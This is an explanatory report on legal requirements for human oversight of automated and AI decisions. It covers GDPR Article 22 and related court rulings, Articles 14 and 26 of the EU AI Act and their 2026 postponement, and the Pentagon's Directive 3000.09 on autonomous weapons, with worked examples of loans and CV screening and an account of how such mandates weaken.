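# Legal requirements for human oversight of AI and the difficulty of repealing them

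## What an oversight mandate is and what repealing one would mean

Several laws and official policies require that a person keep some control over what an AI system decides. The best known are a rule in the European Union's data protection law, another in its AI Act, and a US Department of Defense policy on weapons. The oldest dates from 2012 and the newest from 2024. Lawmakers and officials in Europe and the United States are now delaying or rewriting some of them.

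Suppose a woman in Lyon asks her bank for a €15,000 loan, and software scores her application below the bank's threshold. She gets a refusal by email within a minute, and no employee has looked at her file. In a country with no oversight mandate for such decisions, the refusal stands unless the bank chooses to hear her out. In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives her a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. The bank may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with her, if she has explicitly consented, or if a law authorizes it. But where the bank relies on the contract or her consent, she can require it to have a person review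 her case, give her side of the story and contest the refusal.

She may still not get the loan, because the employee who reopens the file may look at the same figures and refuse again. Article 22 also does not help her if an employee had a real part in the original decision, because it covers only solely automated decisions, meaning those made without meaningful human involvement. "Meaningful" implies a reviewer with the authority, information and time to change the outcome, rather than one who clicks "confirm" four hundred times a day.

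### Three forms of mandate

An oversight mandate is a binding rule that a person must make, check or be able to stop a decision that an automated system produces. These duties involve very different amounts of work. If a person must make the decision, the software can only recommend one. Checking can be lighter work, but the AI Act sets a demanding standard for certain systems that identify people remotely by face or other bodily traits. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A person who only has to be able to stop a system may go years without doing so. The rule must also be binding, so a bank that has staff review every refusal because customers like it is under no mandate and can end the practice at any time.

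Mandates also differ in who owes what to whom. Article 22 of the GDPR gives the person affected a right, which the woman in Lyon can invoke against her bank. But lawyers such as Thomas Helbing, in *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, read it as a general prohibition that binds the bank whether or not she objects.

Article 14 of the AI Act, by contrast, puts a duty on the maker of a product, who must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). High-risk systems, such as those used for credit scoring, belong to categories on which the Act imposes its strictest duties short of a ban. Article 26 requires the product's user, whom the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority (European Commission, *Article 26*). A firm that sells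 credit-scoring software must therefore build in a way to disregard or reverse a score, and the bank that uses the software must put somebody suitable in charge of overseeing it. Both duties apply even if the loan applicant never asks for oversight or learns of it.

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, creates a duty within a chain of command. Its current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the people who command or operate them. This standard does not require a person to approve each strike. The directive applies to organizations inside the department and contains no procedure for outsiders to complain about a breach.

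These differences affect who would notice a repeal. Abolishing a right takes something from people who might have used it. Dropping a product duty saves particular companies money, while the loss is spread thinly over everyone the product might one day affect. A change to an internal military policy could go largely unnoticed outside the department and the congressional committees that oversee it.

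### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers, soldiers and lawyers often describe the person's role in relation to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, settles on an action and carries it out. A human is in the loop if the system cannot act until a person decides, on the loop if the system acts by itself while a person watches and can halt it, and out of the loop if the system acts and nobody intervenes. A loan officer who reads each score and then decides is in the loop, while one who watches refusals go out and can recall them is on the loop. The staff of the bank in Lyon were out of the loop because they never saw the file.

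The vocabulary is most developed for weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches it to the Pentagon's categories. A semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets that an operator has selected, has a human in the loop. An operator-supervised weapon has a human on the loop. A weapon that selects and engages targets without further intervention once someone has activated it has the human out of the loop. The glossary of the Pentagon's directive, however, counts the supervised weapon as a kind of autonomous weapon, because it too can select and engage targets without further input.

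Which category a machine belongs to depends on orders as much as on engineering. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision on whether to engage, which puts the human in the loop. A looser rule could therefore change what such a weapon does without any change to the weapon itself. Similarly, a bank whose officers now approve every score from its credit software could start sending the scores straight to customers.

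None of the three texts simply assigns the human a position in, on or out of the loop. Article 22 comes closest to requiring a person in the loop, but its exceptions let software decide alone as long as a person steps in afterward on request, and the loop vocabulary has no good name for that arrangement. Article 14 requires that a human be able to override and interrupt the system, which puts the human at least on the loop. Directive 3000.09 allows all three positions, though senior officials must approve most weapons that select targets without an operator, once before development and again before use. The Congressional Research Service stresses that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports.

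### Which body can change the rule

How hard a mandate is to repeal depends first on its legal rank, meaning which body made it and which body can repeal it.

The GDPR and the AI Act are EU regulations, which apply in every member state without separate national legislation. To adopt or change a regulation, the European Commission must propose the measure, and the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, must both agree to it. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), the first substantive amendment to the AI Act, had to pass through all three institutions, with formal opinions from the European Central Bank and two advisory committees. It also created a narrower procedure that lets the Commission limit particular AI Act duties by delegated act where other EU product law already gives equal protection. A delegated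 act is a measure by which the Commission amends or supplements parts of an EU law under powers granted by that law.

A country's legislature can amend or repeal a national statute on its own. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU, under a 2018 act cited in *Article 22A*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Parliament could then rewrite Article 22 for the UK without the EU's approval, and it has since done so.

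Directive 3000.09 is a Defense Department policy, not a statute or a "directive" in the EU's sense, which is a piece of legislation. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued the first version in November 2012, and Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved its replacement in January 2023. The department's leaders can replace it again the same way, without a vote in Congress. Congress has imposed reporting duties that make changes visible but do not prevent them. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Secretary must notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days and explain it, notify Congress of any waiver, and report every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

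That could change. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defense act that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished marking up on June 10, 2026. The act would write both the "appropriate levels" standard and the existing review process into statute, so the department could no longer drop either on its own.

### How a mandate weakens

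Repeal removes an obligation and nothing else. If the EU struck out Article 22, no bank would have to dismiss its loan officers. Banks would simply become free to do without them, and the woman in Lyon would depend on her bank's goodwill or on some other rule. There may well be one. Article 14 would still require that credit-scoring software permit human oversight, once that article applies. In the same way, the law of war would go on binding American commanders if the Pentagon canceled Directive 3000.09 outright. Because mandates overlap with other law, repealing one can change less than it seems to. A mandate can also lose much of its force with no repeal at all. The ways in which it can weaken are these:

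- Repeal deletes a rule. In June 2026 President Trump revoked certain Biden-era restrictions on AI in national security agencies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.
- Amendment changes its terms, as when the UK replaced Article 22 with an Article 22A that turns on "meaningful human involvement."
- Postponement moves the date on which it starts to bind. The EU put off the AI Act's duties for credit assessment and other stand-alone high-risk uses from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports.
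- Waiver lifts it for a particular case. The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon when there is "urgent military need."
- Narrow interpretation shrinks what it demands. A company might count a cursory glance as "effective" oversight, since clear standards for that word are still lacking, a gap that *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out.
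- Non-enforcement leaves it without consequences. Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes a 2019 congressional report that knew of no weapon that had gone through the Pentagon's senior review, by then seven years old.

The Pentagon example is ambiguous. Officials may have neglected the review, no weapon may have needed it yet, or reviews may have taken place in secret. When civil society groups asked in January 2023, a defense official replied that he could not comment on individual systems.

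A relaxation is a lawful reduction of an oversight duty by repeal, amendment, postponement or waiver. A rule is hollowed out when delay, waiver, narrow reading or weak enforcement makes it lose its effect while its text stays in place. The two overlap, and a postponement can be hard to classify. Parliament and the Council justified postponing Article 14 by the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisory bodies, and said they were not lowering the level of protection. That is a respectable reason, and the article's text is still in place, but sellers of credit-scoring software have sixteen months longer than planned before they must comply with it. Whether this was a pause or the start of hollowing out depends on what happens in December 2027.

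Legislators repeal a law by a public vote, so opponents know what to oppose and when. But a law can go unenforced for years without anyone making a decision that a voter or a court could examine.

### Why the question has become practical

These legal texts are still open to change. On October 21, 2026, governments in the Council agreed their position on a package of changes to EU data protection and privacy rules, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents as simplification. Lexie White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that the package includes amendments to the GDPR and now goes to negotiation with the Parliament. The GDPR, which contains Article 22, is therefore open for revision while Article 14 is still a year away from taking effect.

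In the United States the pressure comes from the executive branch. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, of June 2026, ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it annually "to account for the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems." On September 30 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring military drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). As the armed forces field more autonomous weapons, someone will have to decide more often what level of human judgment is "appropriate."

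These disputes raise three questions. The first is what keeps such rules in place, given that a few Pentagon officials can rewrite one of them while changing another requires the agreement of Parliament and the Council. The second is who defends the rules, and why. The third is whether a mandate could legally be relaxed if tests or field data showed that a system does at least as well with less human oversight.

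## The right to a human decision: GDPR Article 22

Article 22 applies only when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the final say on what EU law means, set out these three conditions in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). Lawyers usually call the case SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved.

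The GDPR does not define "decision," and the Court reads the word broadly. It relied partly on recital 71, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the GDPR, under which a decision "may include a measure" evaluating someone. The term covers formal refusals and, in some circumstances, a computer-generated score of a person's ability to repay a loan.

Solely automated decisions often, but not always, involve profiling, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone's reliability, health, performance at work or similar traits. A system that fines drivers based on speed camera images, for example, decides without human involvement but does not profile the drivers.

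Losing a welfare benefit is a legal effect. Recital 71's examples of decisions that meet the threshold are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention. An advertisement for shoes would normally fall well short of it.

### Exceptions and safeguards

Regulators interpret "necessary" narrowly in the exception for contracts, so a bank cannot rely on it merely because software decides faster than staff. A company also cannot justify an automated decision by its "legitimate interests," although these justify much other data processing under the GDPR. The exception for laws lets the EU or a member state authorize automated decisions, for example to detect fraud or tax evasion, if the same law protects the people affected.

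Article 22 lists the three safeguards (human review, a chance to state one's view and a way to contest the result) only for decisions based on a contract or consent. For decisions that a law authorizes, it requires only "suitable measures." The CJEU has held that these measures include the same three safeguards.

A stricter rule covers sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. An automated decision may use such data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and in either case with safeguards. Contractual necessity is not enough. A company may fall under this rule without expecting to, because software can infer sensitive facts from ordinary ones, such as someone's health from their food shopping.

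### From French law to the GDPR

The rule descends from France's data protection law of January 1978. Four years earlier, *Le Monde* had revealed SAFARI, a government plan to link files on citizens through a single identification number, and the outcry led to the law. Its first article required computing to serve every citizen and not to harm human identity, human rights or privacy. Its second barred courts from basing any judgment of a person's behavior on an automated profile, and barred public offices and companies from basing one solely on such a profile. France still bars algorithmic decisions in the legal domain, as the Dutch data protection authority notes in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025).

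The European Commission borrowed the French rule for offices and companies when it proposed a data protection directive in 1990. It argued that people have an interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, and that they lose their influence when powerful institutions judge them by a "data shadow" alone. In its revised proposal of 1992, the Commission added that a computer's result looks objective and beyond dispute, so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. That worry applies just as much to an employee who defers to software, but the rule covered only decisions in which no human played a real part.

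Article 15 of the 1995 directive gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated, for example, their creditworthiness or conduct. It made exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorized by law, but not for consent. Each member state had to write the directive into its own legislation, and the results varied. Britain's 1998 act contained no general ban. According to the law firm Allen & Overy's *WP29 draft guidelines on profiling and automated decision making under the GDPR*, it only let people send an organization written notice not to make automated decisions about them.

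The GDPR replaced the directive in May 2018 with one text for the whole EU. Article 22 added the exception for explicit consent, the express right to human intervention and the rule on sensitive data. It also dropped the requirement that the processing evaluate the person. Recital 71 keeps the old reasons and adds that automated evaluation can rest on inaccurate data and can discriminate.

### A ban or a right to object

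Because Article 22 grants a "right not to be subject to" a decision, lawyers disagreed for years about what happens when nobody invokes the right. On one reading, a company may make automated decisions about people until they object. The wording supports this reading, as does the article's place in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights, next to the right to object. On the other reading, an automated decision is unlawful from the start unless an exception applies. Recital 71 supports this second reading because it lists the cases in which automated decisions "should be allowed," which suggests that they are otherwise prohibited. The exception for consent would also have little purpose if Article 22 were only a right to object, because people who have agreed to an automated decision seldom object to it.

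Suppose a lender uses software to refuse 10,000 applications in a year, and 50 applicants object. If Article 22 is a right to object, the lender owes those 50 people a human decision and has done nothing wrong to the other 9,950. If it is a ban, the lender needs an exception for all 10,000 refusals, and a regulator can act even if no applicant has complained. The difference is large in practice because many people never learn that their refusal was automated.

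The CJEU held in SCHUFA that Article 22 lays down "a prohibition in principle," which applies without individuals having to invoke it. Lawmakers who want to allow more automated decisions must therefore openly permit something now forbidden, and cannot count on people failing to object.

### When a credit score is itself a decision

In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, and she went to court. The administrative court in Wiesbaden then asked the CJEU whether producing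 the score was already a decision under Article 22.

The CJEU held that the score was itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused consumer loans in almost all cases when the score was too low. The CJEU was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ an explanation, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

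This was the Court's first interpretation of Article 22, more than five years after the GDPR took effect (Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide*, 2023). It made a large part of the credit-scoring business unlawful unless an exception applies. It also made a human sign-off at the end of the process less legally significant. In a letter to parliament, the Dutch justice ministry read the ruling as covering cases in which a person takes the final decision but the score mainly determines it (*Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens*, 2025).

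Lower and higher German courts have since disagreed about how a borrower can prove that a score was decisive, as PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes. In April 2025 the regional court in Bayreuth presumed that the score determines lenders' decisions unless SCHUFA shows otherwise, and awarded the claimant €3,000 for several violations. A court in Bamberg awarded €1,000 and prohibited SCHUFA from producing the claimant's score by exclusively automated means. SCHUFA said it would appeal. But higher courts in Munich and Nuremberg demanded specific proof that the score determined the refusal in question, and dismissed claims that lacked it. Two years after the CJEU's ruling, the Wiesbaden court had still not decided OQ's case, and the German legislature was preparing a new statutory basis for scoring.

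The higher courts' position has some merit, since the CJEU made its answer depend on how a lender uses the score. But it puts the burden on the borrower, who sees the refusal and perhaps the score, but rarely the bank's internal rule for applying it.

### The right to an explanation

A second CJEU ruling gives borrowers a better chance of finding out. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved," which Article 15 guarantees to people who face automated decisions. The agency and the customer then disputed what the agency had to tell her, and the question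 went to the CJEU.

According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court ruled on February 27, 2025 that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It might, for example, tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests. A national rule that generally denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as Austria's did, conflicts with the GDPR.

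The explanation supports the other safeguards, because a customer who does not know that an old address lowered her score can say little to the employee who reviews it. The Dutch authority has drafted separate guidance on such explanations. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, the guidance distinguishes a general account of the process from a specific one.

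These remain the leading rulings on Article 22. In a related Bulgarian case, the Sofia District Court sent the CJEU 17 questions in November 2024 about a phone company's automatically calculated bills, including some on human review, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025). But the questions are based on the AI Act and consumer law, so even full answers might do little to change how Article 22 is interpreted.

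### What counts as meaningful involvement

Neither CJEU ruling settles how much a person must do before a decision stops being solely automated. The usual test comes from guidelines that the EU's national data protection authorities adopted in February 2018. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by the Spanish authority (AEPD), quotes the central passage, under which an organization cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement." If somebody routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. According to the law firm Hunton's summary, *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, a real review needs a person with the authority and competence to change the decision. That person should assess all the relevant data, including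 anything the affected individual has added.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens turned this test into practical questions in its consultation draft of March 2025, and published the final guidance that July. Reviewers may need information that the software lacks. For example, software may treat an empty address field as suspicious when the person has a protected address, and a reviewer who has only the same data cannot correct the mistake. Reviewers also need a general understanding of how the system reaches its results, or they must redo the whole assessment to check one output. For specialized work, such as medicine, the authority suggests a team that understands both the subject and the algorithm.

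The authority sets no minimum time per case, because a suitable time depends on the decision, but it warns that daily quotas can undermine a review. Reviewers with formal power to overrule the software may be unable to use it in practice. In one of the authority's examples, a manager sees at once that an automated warning about underperformance has flagged the wrong employee, but no one has explained how to change the record. Reviewers may also hesitate to overrule the software if their employer punishes mistakes harshly.

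Some of the remedies are simple. An employer can have reviewers decide a few cases before they see the software's answer, then compare the two. It can also mix randomly chosen files with those the software flagged, so that reviewers cannot assume every file is a problem. The EU institutions' data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2026), adds that the effort should match the risk, with formal and robust procedures for high-risk processing and lighter ones elsewhere.

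Courts have also examined what human reviewers actually do. In 2021 a district court in Amsterdam accepted Uber's account that employees had reviewed its decisions to deactivate drivers accused of fraud. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, finding that Uber had not shown that its staff's role was much more than symbolic and that the drivers had therefore faced solely automated decisions. The two courts were judging the same review process, which suggests that the test can be unpredictable for an employer that wants to comply.

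### One loan, decided three ways

The example of the woman in Lyon who applied for €15,000 shows why the test matters. Suppose first that her bank's own software calculates the score and sends the refusal, and that no employee sees her file. The refusal is then a decision made by software alone, the kind of case named in recital 71, so the bank needs an exception. If it relies on the contract, it must show that automation was necessary and not just convenient. If it relies on her explicit consent, it doesn't have to show that, but on either basis it must give her the three safeguards. Without an exception, the refusal is unlawful even if she never challenges it.

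Now suppose that the bank puts a clerk between the software and the customer. The clerk handles 400 files in an eight-hour day, or one every 72 seconds, sees only the score and a button marked "confirm," and has never changed a result. Under the regulators' test the decision is still solely automated, and the bank needs the same exception as before. The bank may even be worse off than without the clerk, because if it believes the clerk takes the decision outside Article 22, it has probably not told applicants about automated decisions or offered them a review. The clerk has too little time and no access to the application, and so cannot check whether the software is right. The perfect record of agreement would not by itself prove that the clerk is a formality, since the software could have been right every time.

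In the last version, a loan officer receives the whole application, has half an hour to review it, and may approve a loan that the software would refuse. The officer notices that the woman's income fell for five months, calls her, and learns that she was on parental leave and has since returned to her job. The officer approves the loan because the software had mistaken her leave for a lost job.

If the officer had refused, Article 22 would not have applied, because a person with real influence had made the decision. The woman could still have seen and corrected her data under other parts of the GDPR, but Article 22 would not have entitled her to a second review. In effect, a meaningful review before the decision replaces the right to one afterward. The bank can therefore pay officers to examine every file or only the files of people who complain, which will usually be far fewer.

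Under SCHUFA, if the loan officer's bank buys its scores from an agency and a low score nearly always leads to refusal, producing the score may itself be a solely automated decision by the agency, even if an officer signs the refusal. The bank's best evidence against this would be a record of officers approving low-scoring applicants for good reasons. PayTechLaw therefore advises lenders to document how much weight they give the score and other factors.

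### Enforcement

A breach of Article 22 can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The known penalties are much smaller, and the cases often concern poor explanations as much as a lack of human involvement. In May 2023 Berlin's data protection commissioner fined a bank €300,000 after its software rejected a credit card application from a customer with a good credit rating and a high regular income. When the customer asked why, the bank gave only general information about its scoring and would not explain the specific decision.

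In the Netherlands the ban had almost no practical effect before SCHUFA. The ruling then alarmed public agencies, which use software to select people for inspection, and finance ministers questioned whether the tax authority's profiling was lawful. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised that agencies may select people this way without a specific law if they first examine and address the risk of discrimination, reassess it periodically, and have a person meaningfully assess each selected case. Under that advice, much of the existing practice can continue, but its legality depends on the quality of the human review.

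The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens has so far pressed the point by letter. In August 2025, more than seven years after Article 22 took effect, its *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025) urged the Dutch tax authority to plan how to check whether its automated selection tools complied with the article.

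## Oversight as a product requirement: Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act applies while a company is still designing its system, whereas a court applying Article 22 of the GDPR examines how a particular decision was made. Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. Most AI systems are not high-risk, so the classification largely determines whether anyone has a duty of human oversight under the Act.

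### How a system becomes high-risk

Under Article 6, an AI system can be classified as high-risk because of the product it belongs to or what its maker intends it to do.

The product route depends on Annex I, a list of EU product safety laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the laws in Section A of the list, such as those on medical devices, lifts and toys, and that product needs an outside body's assessment before sale. Software that halts an infusion pump when the dose becomes dangerous would be a typical safety component. Software that only makes the pump more convenient to use would be one only if its failure could endanger a patient.

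Annex III lists uses in eight areas, according to *Employment Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. The areas include biometrics, education, employment, policing, migration and access to essential services such as credit. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the employment entry expressly covers software that analyzes and filters job applications. The Commission can add uses to the list or, under certain conditions, remove them.

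A maker can exempt its system from Annex III if the system poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task such as sorting documents by type. The maker judges this itself, but it must document its assessment before it sells the system, register the system in an EU database, and give national authorities the assessment if they ask for it. Systems that profile people are never exempt, which rules out most software that scores applicants for jobs or loans.

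*EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) explains that, under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a hiring tool that materially influences decisions can be high-risk even if a person makes the final one. An employer who has a recruiter genuinely review each decision may therefore fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR and still be using a high-risk system.

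### What the maker must build

Article 14 aims to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that a maker could reasonably foresee. Its fourth paragraph lists what the people overseeing a system must be able to do, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected results
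- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should question it
- interpret the output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

The item on automation bias is unusual for a product rule because it concerns a weakness in the user rather than a fault in the machine. It is also modest, since the maker only has to help overseers remain aware of the bias, not prevent it, and a company might argue that a paragraph in the manual is enough.

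Makers can build an oversight measure into the system, where technically feasible, or specify one for the user to carry out. For example, a maker of credit-scoring software could program it to hold unusual cases for a loan officer, or instruct banks to have someone check a number of refusals every week. Either way, the measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where people use it.

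All of this concerns what overseers are able to do. A system can comply with Article 14 even if nobody ever overrides it.

### Two people for a face match

The fifth paragraph is stricter. It requires two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a watchlist. If a camera at a concert hall matched a visitor to a list of banned customers, the guards could not turn the visitor away because of the match until two such people had confirmed it.

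The two-person rule has a wide exception. It does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police forces and border agencies are probably the main users of this technology, and their mistakes can lead to an arrest or a deportation. A national parliament can exempt its own police from the Act's most demanding human check without any amendment at EU level, although the rest of Article 14 would still apply.

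### The user's duty to assign staff

Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need, because an override button is of little use to someone who does not know when to press it. The deployer must also follow the maker's instructions and monitor how the system performs. It can organize its own staff as it chooses, and the Act does not set a number of overseers or a minimum time per case.

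Article 26 also makes the use of AI more visible. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that the system is being used. This gives rejected job applicants a reason to ask questions even if they would never have suspected that software was involved. Companies that violate Article 14 or Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, somewhat less than the maximum under the GDPR.

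### Testing the rule on CV screening

Suppose a logistics company receives 2,000 applications for 40 office jobs and uses software to score the CVs. The software sends rejections to the 1,700 lowest scorers, and recruiters read the other 300. The system is high-risk because Annex III lists filtering job applications, and the exemption does not apply because scoring applicants is profiling.

Under Article 14, the maker of the hiring software must tell the company about known weaknesses, for instance that the software handles career breaks badly. It must also give recruiters ways to interpret a score, restore a rejected applicant and stop the rejections altogether. The company must then assign someone with the training and seniority to do these things. Article 14 does not require a recruiter to read the 1,700 files before the rejections go out.

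The wording of Article 14 supports the reading that a human need not approve every output. The power to override an output "in any particular situation" makes most sense if other outputs take effect without anyone's approval. There would also be little need for the two-person rule, which prohibits users from acting on an unconfirmed biometric match, if Article 14 already required a human to approve every output.

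It is harder to say whether such oversight is effective. If the software has wrongly rejected 34 good candidates, or 2 percent of the 1,700, and the overseer reads 100 of the rejected files at random, she will find two of the 34 on average, and about one time in eight she will find none. If the two she finds both have an unusual CV layout, she can search for similar files and have the maker fix the fault. If the errors have no common cause, about 32 good candidates remain rejected. Random checks can reveal a pattern of errors, but they are unlikely to help any one applicant.

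That protection comes from the GDPR. The 1,700 rejections are very probably solely automated decisions, so the company needs one of Article 22's exceptions and must give rejected applicants a human review on request. Complying with Article 14 would not excuse it from these duties. A separate package on data law could change Article 22, and if lawmakers weakened it, Article 14 would not make up for the loss.

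The company could instead have recruiters read all 2,000 applications with the score displayed beside each. If the recruiters had real influence over the decisions, Article 22 would no longer apply, but Article 14 would apply in full. Automation bias would be the main worry, because recruiters would see any low score before reading the CV.

The maker of the CV software assesses its own product before sale, because among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can require an assessment by an outside body. A regulator may therefore look at the oversight features for the first time after something has gone wrong.

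### A standard still in draft

A company that assesses itself needs to know what "effectively" means. The EU usually addresses such questions with a harmonised standard, a technical document that translates a legal requirement into specifications. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a product that complies with such a standard is presumed to satisfy the law unless the authorities prove otherwise. The presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Using a standard is voluntary, but a company that does not use one has to justify its own solution.

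In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for high-risk AI systems. They missed the first deadline, April 2025, and an extended one, August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service. In October 2025 they adopted what they called exceptional and temporary measures to speed up the work, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If a draft gets a positive result in the public enquiry, they can skip the final vote and leave the comments they receive for the next edition.

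The standard on human oversight is among the late ones. A project record at ISS, Serbia's standards institute, shows that its drafters first planned to cover logging, transparency and oversight in a single document. A separate part was registered as a new project only in March 2026, and it still combined oversight with transparency. The resulting draft, prEN 18229-3, covers only oversight. DIN, Germany's standards institute, published it on August 7, 2026 and accepted comments until October 7 (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026).

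Judging by DIN's table of contents, the draft divides oversight measures into review after the fact, intervention when an alert sounds, and continuous monitoring. None of these requires a person to approve each output in advance. One clause covers systems too fast for a person to intervene in real time, and another covers overloaded overseers. The draft also treats awareness of automation bias separately from testing for it, so mentioning the bias in the manual may not be enough.

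*AI trustworthiness framework*, a summary by the British institute BSI, states that the draft is not specific to any sector. The draft is therefore meant to serve makers of both CV software and medical devices, and it will probably leave them much to work out themselves.

By late October 2026, CEN and CENELEC had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management. The others, including the one on oversight, were still in development. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that the Commission is drafting guidelines to use if the remaining standards are not ready in 2027.

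The way the standards bodies work has also drawn criticism. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on November 27, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more open. This matters for Article 14 because unelected committees of experts will decide much of what the article means in practice.

### The 2026 amendment

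On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have tied the start to the Commission's confirmation that standards and other support were available. Annex III systems would have had to comply six months after that confirmation, and by December 2, 2027 at the latest. Systems in regulated products would have had twelve months, with a final deadline of August 2, 2028. In its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the trade union body ETUC expected the proposal to have little effect on the standards work itself.

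Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached an agreement on May 7, 2026. The member states' representatives confirmed the compromise text on May 13, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Parliament adopted its position on June 16, and the Council gave its approval on June 29. The result, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on July 27, six days before the high-risk duties were to begin.

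The legislators dropped the movable start and made the Commission's two latest possible start dates fixed. Annex III systems, such as CV filters and credit scoring, must comply from December 2, 2027, and AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028. Companies can now plan for a known date, and the Commission cannot delay the duties by withholding its confirmation. But the duties will not start sooner if the standards arrive early.

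Article 14 did not change. The amending regulation's list of changes goes from Article 11 to Article 17, and later from Article 25 to Article 27, so Article 26 also kept its wording. The European Commission marks new and amended passages in its online text of the Act and has marked none in Article 14.

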